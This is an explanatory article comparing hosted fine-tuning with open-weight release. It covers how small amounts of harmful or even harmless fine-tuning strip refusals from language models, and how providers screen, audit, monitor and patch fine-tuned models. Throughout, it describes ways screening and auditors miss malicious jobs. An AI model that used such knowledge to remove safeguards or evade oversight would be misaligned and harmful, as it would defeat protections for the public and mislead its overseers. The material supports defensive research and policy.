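# Hosted fine-tuning versus open-weight release when safety training can be removed

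## Hosted models, hosted fine-tuning and downloadable weights

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, distribute them in two main ways. Some keep a model on their own servers and let customers send it requests over the internet. Others publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. This is called an open-weight release. Hosted fine-tuning is a middle option in which the weights stay on the provider's servers, but a customer can supply data or instructions for further training and then use the retrained model.

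This matters for safety because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a modest amount of further training can remove the refusals. Someone who has the weights can do this training in private, on any suitable hardware. A customer of a fine-tuning service may also be able to remove the refusals, but only on the provider's machines and subject to any screening, identity checks and later corrections the provider imposes. How well those measures work affects what developers should publish and what governments should regulate.

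### Where refusals come from

A language model's training begins with pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage. The developer has the model predict each next word in an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights after every batch to make the predictions slightly better. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not consistently refuse requests of any kind. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Safety training is the part of this later work that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It is one component of alignment, the broader effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and the only component at issue here.

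Ability and refusal therefore come largely from different stages of training. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the source of refusals inside the network by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair of models with about seven billion weights each, copying only the feed-forward layers, one of the network's two main kinds of component, produced refusals to 19, 17 and 27 out of 30 harmful prompts on three tests. Copying only the attention layers, the other main kind, produced 5, 2 and 10. When the researchers divided the feed-forward layers into blocks, the same middle block was the most useful to copy in all six of their searches. The models and samples were small, and copying worked poorly on one of the tests in the second pair. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if refusal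 were added to a network that already had its abilities. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also reports that earlier researchers saw later training change how a model represents refusal while its representations of knowledge stayed in place.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traced much of the fragility of safety training to the opening of the answer. Most of the difference that the training made was in the first few tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A model that has begun with an apology tends to go on and refuse, so a developer can get good safety scores from training that teaches the model little more than to open with an apology.

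In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 harmful instructions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and half the answers began with the same few words. For 1,000 ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in only about 1% of answers. Separately, they found that a model learned to give a fixed refusal about as fast as an arbitrary, unrelated sentence, in roughly 100 training steps. They infer that stock refusals are a narrow pattern with little connection to the meaning of the request, and that this pattern is as easy to overwrite as it is to learn. Training on refusals that explain what is wrong with the particular request helped, but not nearly enough. On Mistral-7B, this method did best of the nine variants they tried, but the share of harmful answers still rose from 10.5% to 70.1% after a further round of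 fine-tuning.

### The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo

In August 2023 OpenAI opened a self-serve fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Customers uploaded example conversations, and OpenAI trained a private version of the model on them. Customers could send requests to that version but never received its weights. Two months later, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that customers could easily undo the model's safeguards through this service.

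Their test used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, drawn from the uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. A stronger model, GPT-4, graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" was the share of answers with the worst grade. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the model had largely stopped refusing harmful requests in general, rather than merely memorising ten bad answers. OpenAI's screening of training data at the time did not stop the fine-tuning jobs.

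Qi and colleagues ran the same experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised its harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred examples raised it to 80.0%. With ten examples, the hosted model lost more of its safeguards than the downloadable one. The two models differ in too many ways for this to show that hosting makes safeguards easier to remove, but it does show that keeping weights on a server doesn't protect their safety training.

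The retrained models kept their ordinary abilities and did slightly better on some tasks. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, concludes that fine-tuning removed the guardrails and exposed harmful behaviour the models were already capable of, rather than teaching them new harmful behaviour. The small number of examples needed also supports this conclusion. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, and a hundred or fewer were enough to undo most of it.

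Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models less safe. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. (The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt.) Llama-2's harmfulness rate also rose, but by less.

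The mathematics of fine-tuning makes this less surprising. Write θ for the model's current weights, and suppose the customer supplies m examples, each with a standing instruction s, a user's message u and a desired answer a. Training searches for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), for i = 1 to m

Here p is the probability that the changed model gives the desired answer. The sum covers only the customer's examples. If a change in the weights improves the model's answers about cooking and also weakens its refusals, only the improvement affects the sum. Qi and colleagues suggest two ways this weakening happens. The model may forget its earlier training, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

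GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing, so the specific figures are now historical. They also measure whether a model answers, as judged by another model, and not whether the answer would help anyone do harm. The basic finding has held up, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites the 2023 study and later ones as evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and that a handful of harmful examples can weaken them far more than their number would suggest.

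Qi and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones, and the Stanford brief advised policymakers to worry less about the distinction between open and closed. Yet Qi and colleagues also pointed out that a provider has far more control over a fine-tuning job than a developer has over published weights. When they mixed 100 safety examples into a set of 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. A host can require such mixing, whereas someone training downloaded weights can leave the safety examples out. But 23.0% is still more than ten times the original 1.8%. If customers can retrain hosted models and the host's countermeasures repair only part of the damage, it is unclear how much safety hosting adds.

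### Structured access and its two conditions

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) predates these experiments and makes the fullest case for hosting. It proposes that developers keep the weights and let people use the model through a controlled service. Shevlane observes that a model is both information, a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work. Publishing the file gives away both, while a hosted service lets people use the tool without the information they would need to rebuild it.

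Structured access, in Shevlane's sense, requires the developer to restrict how people use the system and to prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Some restrictions are built into the software, such as trained refusals. Others are procedural. The developer decides who gets an account and for what purpose, monitors what customers do, limits the number of requests and cuts off those who break the rules. Preventing modification matters because trained refusals are of little use against someone who can retrain the model until it no longer refuses.

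Shevlane argued that withholding selected information could not prevent a technology's bad uses while allowing its good ones, because he saw no "sweet spot" at which users know enough for only the good uses. Information also spreads, and the person who shared it cannot take it back. His shorter summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this to the old problem in technology policy that a technology's effects may be irreversible by the time they are clear. A developer who still holds the model can restrict or withdraw access once harm becomes apparent. Shevlane conceded that this arrangement concentrates power in the developer's hands, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules instead.

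Shevlane also foresaw hosted fine-tuning, which OpenAI was then planning for GPT-3. He expected customers to make changes "at arm's length", with the developer vetting each proposed change for safety. Self-serve fine-tuning is less tightly controlled. OpenAI says thousands of organisations have since trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service, and it is hard to imagine people closely vetting every job at that volume.

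Hosted fine-tuning therefore partly relaxes Shevlane's second condition. The customer can alter the model's behaviour, including its refusals, and so can remove a restriction built into the software. But the customer still cannot copy the weights and must send every request through the provider's account system. These procedural restrictions remain, and the provider has to rely on them more because the model's refusals may be gone.

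### Five levels of access

Model release runs along a gradient from fully closed to fully open, a description that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to the researcher Irene Solaiman. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven options along that gradient. Neither scheme separates fine-tuning services by who ends up with the retrained model, a distinction that matters a great deal here.

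OpenAI keeps the fine-tuned versions of its models on its own servers and shuts them down on the same schedule as their base models. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service to new jobs, and from January 2027 even its remaining active customers will be unable to start them. Microsoft offers hosted fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o on similar terms but sets the retirement dates itself. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, runs a training service called *Tinker* that fine-tunes open-weight models on the company's machines and lets customers download the results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Downloading Weights* explains that the download is an adapter, a small set of added weights that stores the customer's fine-tuning and works only with its base model. Tinker's customers also write their own training procedure, whereas Qi and colleagues could adjust only the number of passes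 through the data in OpenAI's.

In July 2026 the same company, Thinking Machines Lab, published the full weights of its own 975-billion-parameter model, Inkling, "so that people can make it their own" (*Inkling*, 2026).

| Level of access | Who can see use | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chat only, through an app or website | The provider | The provider | The provider |
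| 2. Programmatic access, where customers' own software sends the requests | The provider sees the requests; the customer may know more about the people behind them | The provider | The provider |
| 3. Hosted fine-tuning, provider keeps the result (OpenAI, Microsoft) | The provider sees the training data and the later requests | The provider, and the customer within limits that the provider sets | The provider |
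| 4. Hosted fine-tuning, customer can download the result (Tinker) | The provider during training; after the download, only whoever runs the model | The customer, first on the provider's servers and then anywhere | The provider can end the service but cannot recall the download |
| 5. Published weights (Inkling, Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Only whoever runs a copy | Anyone with a copy | No one |

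At the first two levels, the provider holds all three powers. People may still get past a model's refusals with cleverly worded requests, but when the provider finds a fix, it can apply it for every user at once, as Bengio and colleagues note. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

At Level 3, the customer gains some power to change the model, but the provider can still see how it is used and withdraw it. The provider therefore has a chance to notice that the refusals have gone, or that someone is exploiting their absence, and to respond. Hosting does not guarantee that the refusals survive, and it helps only if providers look, if misuse is recognisable in training data or later requests, and if they act in time, since closing an account, however quickly, does not take back answers the customer has already read.

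Level 4 looks like level 3 but works more like level 5. An adapter for a closed model would be useless to anyone without that model's weights. Tinker's adapters are for models whose weights are already public, so a customer can run the fine-tuned model anywhere with enough computing power. A customer the provider turns away can also rent machines elsewhere and train the same base model there. The provider's screening therefore adds only inconvenience and some engineering work, which may deter casual users, but determined ones can get around it.

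Bengio and colleagues mention several advantages of Level 5, including adaptation to minority languages that large companies neglect, independent testing by outside researchers, and the ability to process sensitive data without sending it to a third party. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for international cooperation on open weights mainly because, once weights are released, the risks spread across borders irreversibly and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Developers are working on tamper-resistant safeguards, which take more data, computing and skill to remove from downloaded weights. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people find these models, can also take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a motivated one can still get a copy that somebody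 else has saved or posted elsewhere.

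## How providers screen fine-tuning jobs

A company that hosts fine-tuning can step in at four points: when the customer uploads training data, during training, when the trained model is ready for testing, and while people use it. Someone who downloads the weights and trains them independently faces none of these checks.

A hypothetical firm makes software for poison-control centres, which advise callers about overdoses and accidental poisonings. It uploads 2,000 past questions with pharmacist-approved answers and wants a model that answers in the same way. The firm is honest, but its data are full of drugs, doses and suicide attempts, and the model has to answer questions that a general chatbot might refuse.

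### Checking the uploaded data

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a typical first check. Before training starts, automated filters search the data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. If they find any above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer pays nothing and gets a message naming the categories found. A poison-control firm could easily fail this check because its data mentions self-harm.

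Filtering the training data is the easiest way to stop a bad job. The provider can read every example, but it cannot see how the examples will affect the model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that filtering does nothing about data that are not overtly harmful but still weaken the model's safety training, as the everyday instructions in Qi and colleagues' experiments did.

Filters also miss harmful data and flag harmless data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation tool on datasets that researchers had built to remove a model's safeguards. The tool flagged nothing in most of these datasets, but it flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, including a passage about why people fear death.

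### Constraining the training

Because the provider runs the training, it can also change how the model learns. The simplest way is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate two-stage method.

In the first stage, before any customer submits data, the provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests while looking for weights around which the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is nearly flat on harmful examples. Each training step follows the slope of the loss, so where the slope is small, a harmful example in a customer's data can change the weights only slightly. The provider also simulates a small amount of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to still prefer refusing afterward.

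Weak pushes can still add up, so the second stage gives suspicious examples less influence during the customer's own job. For an example with user's message u and desired answer a, the training program computes a score:

r = log [ p(a | u) / p(refusal | u) ]

Here p is the probability under the current model, and "refusal" is a stock sentence declining the request. A model that still has its safety training should find a refusal fairly likely after a harmful request, which makes r low. Example i in a batch then gets the weight

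wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

where the sum runs over the batch and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. If τ is 1 and a batch holds two examples with scores of 2 and −2, their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the model learns almost nothing from the second. The program recalculates the weights at every step.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with four tasks, making a fifth of the training examples harmful, and gave each fine-tuned model 699 malicious prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning, a moderation model classed an average of 33.57% of the answers as harmful. With Antibody, the figure fell to 7.04% and average performance on the customer's task rose slightly. When that task was solving school maths problems, flattening the loss cut the harmful share from 23.94% to 13.02%, the weighting brought it down further to 4.44%, and the training against simulated damage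 reduced it to 1.24%.

The average hides a poor result on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, where the harmful share was 24.18%, compared with 11.44% for an older defence called Lisa. On the three narrow tasks (maths problems, judging film reviews and sorting news stories), it stayed below 1.5%. A possible reason, based on Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics, is that learning from a harmless example changes a model most on similar inputs, and an open-ended question is more like a harmful request than a film review is. The AlpacaEval training also made 100 passes through the data instead of 20, so damage had longer to accumulate. Either way, a poison-control assistant's work is more like AlpacaEval than like judging film reviews.

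Long training is a problem for other such defences too. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some existing defences failed as early as the fifth pass of continued fine-tuning. A host can at least cap the number of passes.

With Antibody, providers do not have to decide which customers are malicious. It treats every job the same way, and an honest example with a low score has less effect on the model. The poison-control firm's job would not be rejected, but its model might learn least from the firm's most important questions. Antibody's weakness is that its weights depend on the model's existing ability to recognize what to refuse, so they are of little use when an example does not look like something to refuse.

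### Testing and repairing the finished model

After training, the provider can test the model's behaviour instead of examining its training data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm that the company tests each finished model for, from harassment to instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model in a private workspace and blocks it if harmful answers are too frequent. It keeps only the result, "deployable or not deployable", which protects confidential data but leaves little evidence for anyone who later investigates misuse.

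Testing can catch accidental damage that no data filter would find, but it misses any behaviour that the test questions fail to bring out. In experiments for *CANARY* (2026), researchers mixed harmful medical advice into training data in rising proportions. Tests of the model's answers first detected the contamination when it made up 7.5% of the data, and even then at most 4 of 30 answers were harmful. *CANARY* proposes monitoring the model's internal activity instead. That signal did not react to two kinds of harmless training data, which suggests it was detecting harm and not just any change in the model.

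Suppose a model fails its test. The provider could throw it away, but an honest customer would want it repaired, and that is harder than it sounds. As *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* notes, the provider may not know which examples did the damage or how they altered the model. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, try to get round this with a repair that needs no such diagnosis:

1. Before the customer's job, the provider strengthens and weakens each layer of the original model in turn by 10% or 20%. It counts how often the model then refuses harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill time". This identifies the layer that most increases refusals when strengthened and the layer that most reduces them.
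2. The customer's fine-tuning runs as usual.
3. The provider trains a small repair adapter on those two layers only, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers.
4. When the model is in use, a program compares its internal representation of each incoming request with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. Requests closer to the harmful ones go through the adapter. All others go to the customer's model, unrepaired.

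When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to judge film reviews on data that was between 0% and 20% harmful, SLDR cut the average share of unsafe answers from 11.54% to 0.08%. Accuracy on the reviews barely fell, from 92.39% to 92.32%. Even when all the training data was harmful, SLDR cut the share of unsafe answers from 36.7% to 0.2%. It worked almost as well on three other collections of harmful prompts. But on one set of requests in a form unlike the examples used to build the defence, 61.53% of answers were still unsafe, barely better than the 66.82% without it. The tests also used small models and mostly narrow tasks.

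SLDR works only for a host, because its last step runs on every request and anyone running their own copy could leave out the adapter. It might also cause problems for the poison-control firm, whose ordinary questions could look harmful enough to go through the repaired version and be refused.

Neither Antibody nor SLDR is likely to be enough alone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences built for one phase of fine-tuning against attacks from another and found that they rarely worked. How well a defence worked also depended on the model, so a provider would have to repeat the tests for each model it offers.

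### Monitoring the model in use

The last stage at which a provider can act continues for as long as the customer sends requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that sort requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and a customer whose requests are repeatedly rated high-risk gets a warning and can eventually lose access. Customers can choose to attach a coded identifier to each of their own users, which lets OpenAI block one person without cutting off the whole company. OpenAI says it also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but for these it describes the 13-category test before deployment, not this monitoring of requests.

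Monitoring shows what people actually ask, including things no test anticipated, and can reveal patterns that build over weeks. It does not show why they ask, because a pharmacist and a poisoner could send identical questions about a lethal dose. If a poison-control firm forwards its users' questions without identifiers, the provider also cannot tell whether fifty questions came from fifty people or from one.

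### Auditing the whole job

In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues found a fundamental limit to how much misuse providers can prevent by checking training examples or requests one at a time. Providers can instead consider the data and the finished model together, which Egler and colleagues set out to automate.

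Their auditor is an AI agent, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) that can use software tools. It receives the training data and both the original and fine-tuned models. It can read examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, put the same question to both models, run its own code, and test the fine-tuned model on the 330 harmful prompts that Qi and colleagues used. It can also adapt that test to anything suspicious in the data. The agent decides which tools to use and in what order. It then writes its reasons and gives a risk score from 0 to 10, where 9 or 10 means severe and systematic safety failures. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as malicious.

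Egler and colleagues tried the auditor on eight malicious models, reproduced from earlier research, and five harmless ones. They had made all 13 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, whose safeguards had not stopped the malicious jobs. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools. Some of the results, as the share of audits that correctly flagged a malicious model, were:

| Tools available to the auditor | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
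|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test of 330 harmful prompts | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading the data and questioning both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor's detection rate was 56.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, but it detected some much less often than others, and a well-informed attacker would choose one of the harder ones to detect. Allowing a false-positive rate of 5% would have raised detection by only four percentage points.

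The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it reflects a single false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models run for that set of tools, and the researchers set the threshold using the same audits. The rate could be several times higher among a real provider's customers. It could also be lower, since some of the five harmless models were deliberately difficult cases.

The auditor mistakenly raised alarms about some harmless models. One, trained on text in Kashmiri, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful or coherent. Another had learned from examples of insecure code written for teaching. A third, trained on links between proteins and diseases, received high scores because the auditor mistook the material for false medical information. The alarm about the Kashmiri model was partly right, because the model was less safe even though its maker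 had done nothing wrong. An auditor can find evidence that a model has lost some of its safeguards, but it cannot establish from this alone whether the customer wanted that to happen.

Price is less of an obstacle. An audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. However, the $1 auditor only read the data and questioned the models, and it caught 20.3% of the malicious models at the 1% rate. The version that caught 56.2% cost more. Egler and colleagues say that the auditor needs more work before providers can deploy it, and that attackers could still often get past it. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model now, and a newer one might do better.

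### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and its auditor detects 60% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. (These numbers are invented, though the last two are close to the study's.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
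| Malicious jobs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Honest jobs | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only 6 of about 106 alarms are genuine, or roughly one in eighteen. In general, if b is the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

d × b / [ d × b + f × (1 − b) ]

Better detection barely changes this. An auditor that caught all ten malicious jobs would still raise about 100 false alarms, so one alarm in eleven would be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine at 60% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.06%, and no test on five harmless models could establish a rate that low. The share of genuine alarms also depends heavily on b, and nobody outside the providers knows its true value. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious instead of 10, more than a third of the alarms would be genuine.

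If a human reviewer needs two hours for each of the 106 flagged jobs, finding six malicious customers would take over five weeks of full-time work. The reviewer would also need to know enough pharmacology to check that the poison-control firm's data are what they appear to be, and would have to read records that the firm may have promised to keep confidential.

A second automated audit of the flagged jobs is cheaper, but it would tend to repeat the first one's errors because the same unusual data cause trouble each time. If the errors were random, it would leave about four malicious jobs and one honest one. Egler and colleagues had more success with a lead auditor that read the reports of ten separate audits, then investigated further. Using only the training data and questions to the two models, it caught 49.4% of the malicious models with no false alarms, while a single auditor with the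 same tools caught 5.6%. This method would cost at least ten times as much as a single audit, but a provider could reserve it for jobs that a cheaper check had flagged.

The alternative is to let software decide, and the published procedures of OpenAI and Microsoft tend toward this approach. A customer whose job fails learns which categories caused the failure and can change the data and try again. This helps honest customers fix problems, but it also helps someone trying to get a bad dataset accepted.

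Customers have complained on OpenAI's developer forum about having fine-tuning jobs blocked. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer says that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe even though its moderation tool had flagged nothing and the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a dataset that had once passed began to fail. The customer was told that OpenAI had rolled out an update and that they might need to wait a day or two before trying again. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a customer building a therapy assistant could find no way to contest a rejection. These individual complaints cannot show how common such errors are. A delay of a day or two is acceptable if it stops a serious crime. But a business that cannot get an answer can download an open-weight model and train it without screening, so the provider loses a customer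 without making anyone safer.

### Should a developer count on screening?

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, thinks the weaknesses of screening should change how developers judge their models. Its *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1, complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning. FAR.AI calls a model with the same abilities as the original but no safeguards its "evil twin". *Jailbreak-Tuning*, also from FAR.AI, found that newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. It concludes that until someone finds tamper-resistant safeguards, companies and policymakers should treat releasing any fine-tunable model as also releasing its evil twin.

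In practice, this means testing what a model can do without its refusals before offering it for fine-tuning. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), a FAR.AI position paper, asks companies to publish the results of risk tests run both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards approximate the worst case. If those results are alarming, a low risk score with safeguards in place is reassuring only to the extent that the safeguards are strong.

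Screening may still reduce harm. Even a safeguard that someone can defeat may deter people who fear being caught, slow down the rest, and leave the provider with a name or a payment record. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might measure the delay. A red team playing the part of attackers tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours spent. The developer then adjusts the curves for other obstacles, such as account bans, and estimates whether the remaining risk is below a limit set in advance. This method counts the extra effort an attacker needs to get past a safeguard, whereas FAR.AI's rule gives the safeguard no credit.

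How much protection screening gives depends on what the provider does after an alarm. Suppose an attacker submits three jobs and the provider has a 60% chance of catching each, independently of the others. There is a 78% chance that at least one job gets through and a 94% chance that at least one raises an alarm. If the provider only rejects the flagged file and lets the attacker try again, the attacker will probably succeed. If the provider responds to the first alarm by examining the customer's other jobs and shutting them out, the attacker has at best a 40% chance, that of getting through on the first attempt. Even then, the model stays on a server where the provider can still find it and switch it off. Fine-tuning downloaded weights triggers no alarm. FAR.AI's rule is therefore a sound way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to offer for fine-tuning, but it overstates the risk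 from a hosted model if the provider follows up its alarms.

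## Patching, revoking and withdrawing a hosted model

Some flaws will get past every check, so much of the case for hosting depends on what a provider can do after finding one. "Patching" can mean several different changes, and some of them don't affect versions of the model that customers have already fine-tuned.

### Five ways to respond to a flaw

The fastest technical fix is to retrain a classifier, which a provider can do without changing the model it protects. Many providers run these smaller AI systems to read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, retrained a classifier after researchers got past the safeguards of its new model, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It was ready within 18 days of the US government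 raising the problem. However, it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

A classifier reads text, so it can protect a fine-tuned version as well as the original, as long as the host sends that version's traffic through it. If a customer's training has removed the model's refusals, a classifier may be the only technical patch that helps.

Retraining the base model can correct the flaw itself, but it takes longer, and developers often offer the corrected model alongside the old one. Many businesses prefer this because a sudden change in a model's behaviour can break software built around it. OpenAI, for example, still offers two versions of GPT-4o, dated August and November 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses the word "legacy" for models that "no longer receive updates", though customers can keep using them until OpenAI shuts them down.

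Customers' fine-tuned versions need their own repairs. The provider can rerun each customer's training on the corrected model, or add something like SLDR's repair adapter to each version. Rerunning 100,000 jobs would cost OpenAI $12 million at $120 each, the average in Egler and colleagues' study, and someone would still have to check that the new versions worked properly. The provider would also need to have kept the training data. If that data removed the refusals the first time, it could well do so again.

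The last two responses cut off access. Suspending an account stops one customer from using any of its hosted versions, but other customers can still exploit the same flaw. Shutting down the base model cuts off access for all customers.

| Response | Rough speed | Does it reach versions already fine-tuned? |
|---|---|---|
| Update an external filter | Days to weeks | Yes, if their traffic goes through the filter |
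| Retrain the base model | Weeks to months | No |
| Repair fine-tuned versions | Weeks or more, depending on how many there are | Only the ones the provider repairs |
| Suspend an account | Minutes, once someone decides to | All of that customer's hosted versions |
| Shut down the base model | Hours in an emergency, months for a planned retirement | All hosted versions |

More serious flaws call for more drastic responses. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each way of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. In the worst cases, such as an ongoing attack on a power grid, Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity.

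### Why a fine-tuned version can miss a fix

A fix to the base model does not automatically carry over to fine-tuned versions because an adapter records changes to one particular set of weights. In LoRA, a common way of making adapters, each layer that the adapter changes has a large table of numbers, W. Fine-tuning leaves W frozen and learns two much smaller tables, B and A. The fine-tuned layer then uses

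W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

where r sets the size of the small tables and α is a fixed scaling number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A host can therefore keep one copy of the base model and store a small file for each customer.

Suppose the provider corrects a flaw by changing W to W + F. The customer's version still uses the old W plus its adapter, so it doesn't contain F. The provider could attach the old adapter to the new base, but B and A were trained to work with the old W, so the combination might do the customer's job badly. Nebius, another company that hosts fine-tuning, tells customers in its guide *Merging LoRA Adapters* to use "the exact same base model" that they trained on, and Thinking Machines Lab gives the same instruction for Tinker. If the new model's layers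 are a different size, the old adapter won't fit.

Even an adapter that fits the corrected model can cancel the fix. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of harmful request whenever an internal score is above zero. The old base model scores −1, so it answers. The fix adds 2, which raises the score to +1, and the corrected model refuses. But the customer's fine-tuning lowered the score by 1.5. When the adapter is attached to the corrected model, the score falls to −0.5 and the model answers again. Effects in real networks don't add up this neatly, which makes the result harder to predict, so the provider would have to test every combination of adapter and corrected model.

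Storing a full copy of the fine-tuned weights instead of an adapter does not solve this, because the copy also comes from the old base model and lacks any corrections the provider made later.

### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

Fine-tuned versions can therefore stay in use long after the provider has moved on to better models. They can even outlast the service that produced them, as OpenAI's decision to close its self-serve fine-tuning shows. OpenAI set three dates:

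| Date | Who loses the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run fine-tuning |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining active customers |

Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers it was doing so because newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, writing good prompts is now "cheaper and faster", and it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. Safety is not among the reasons quoted. In a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that OpenAI might be trying to save money.

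None of the three dates shuts down existing fine-tuned models, which keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and scheduled the fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026, more than three years later. By then, GPT-3.5 Turbo was several generations old.

OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last customers lose the ability to train new ones. OpenAI says that in some cases customers may be able to keep using their models by arranging dedicated capacity.

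Customers could not have known this in May, because OpenAI did not announce the January shutdown until 14 October. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer with models based on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on them would be wasted. Another developer replied that GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date yet.

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can withdraw a dangerous old model sooner, because the policy makes an exception when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". But a flaw that seems too minor to justify breaking customers' software may remain in fine-tuned versions for the whole notice period and beyond.

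### What Tinker's customers can take with them
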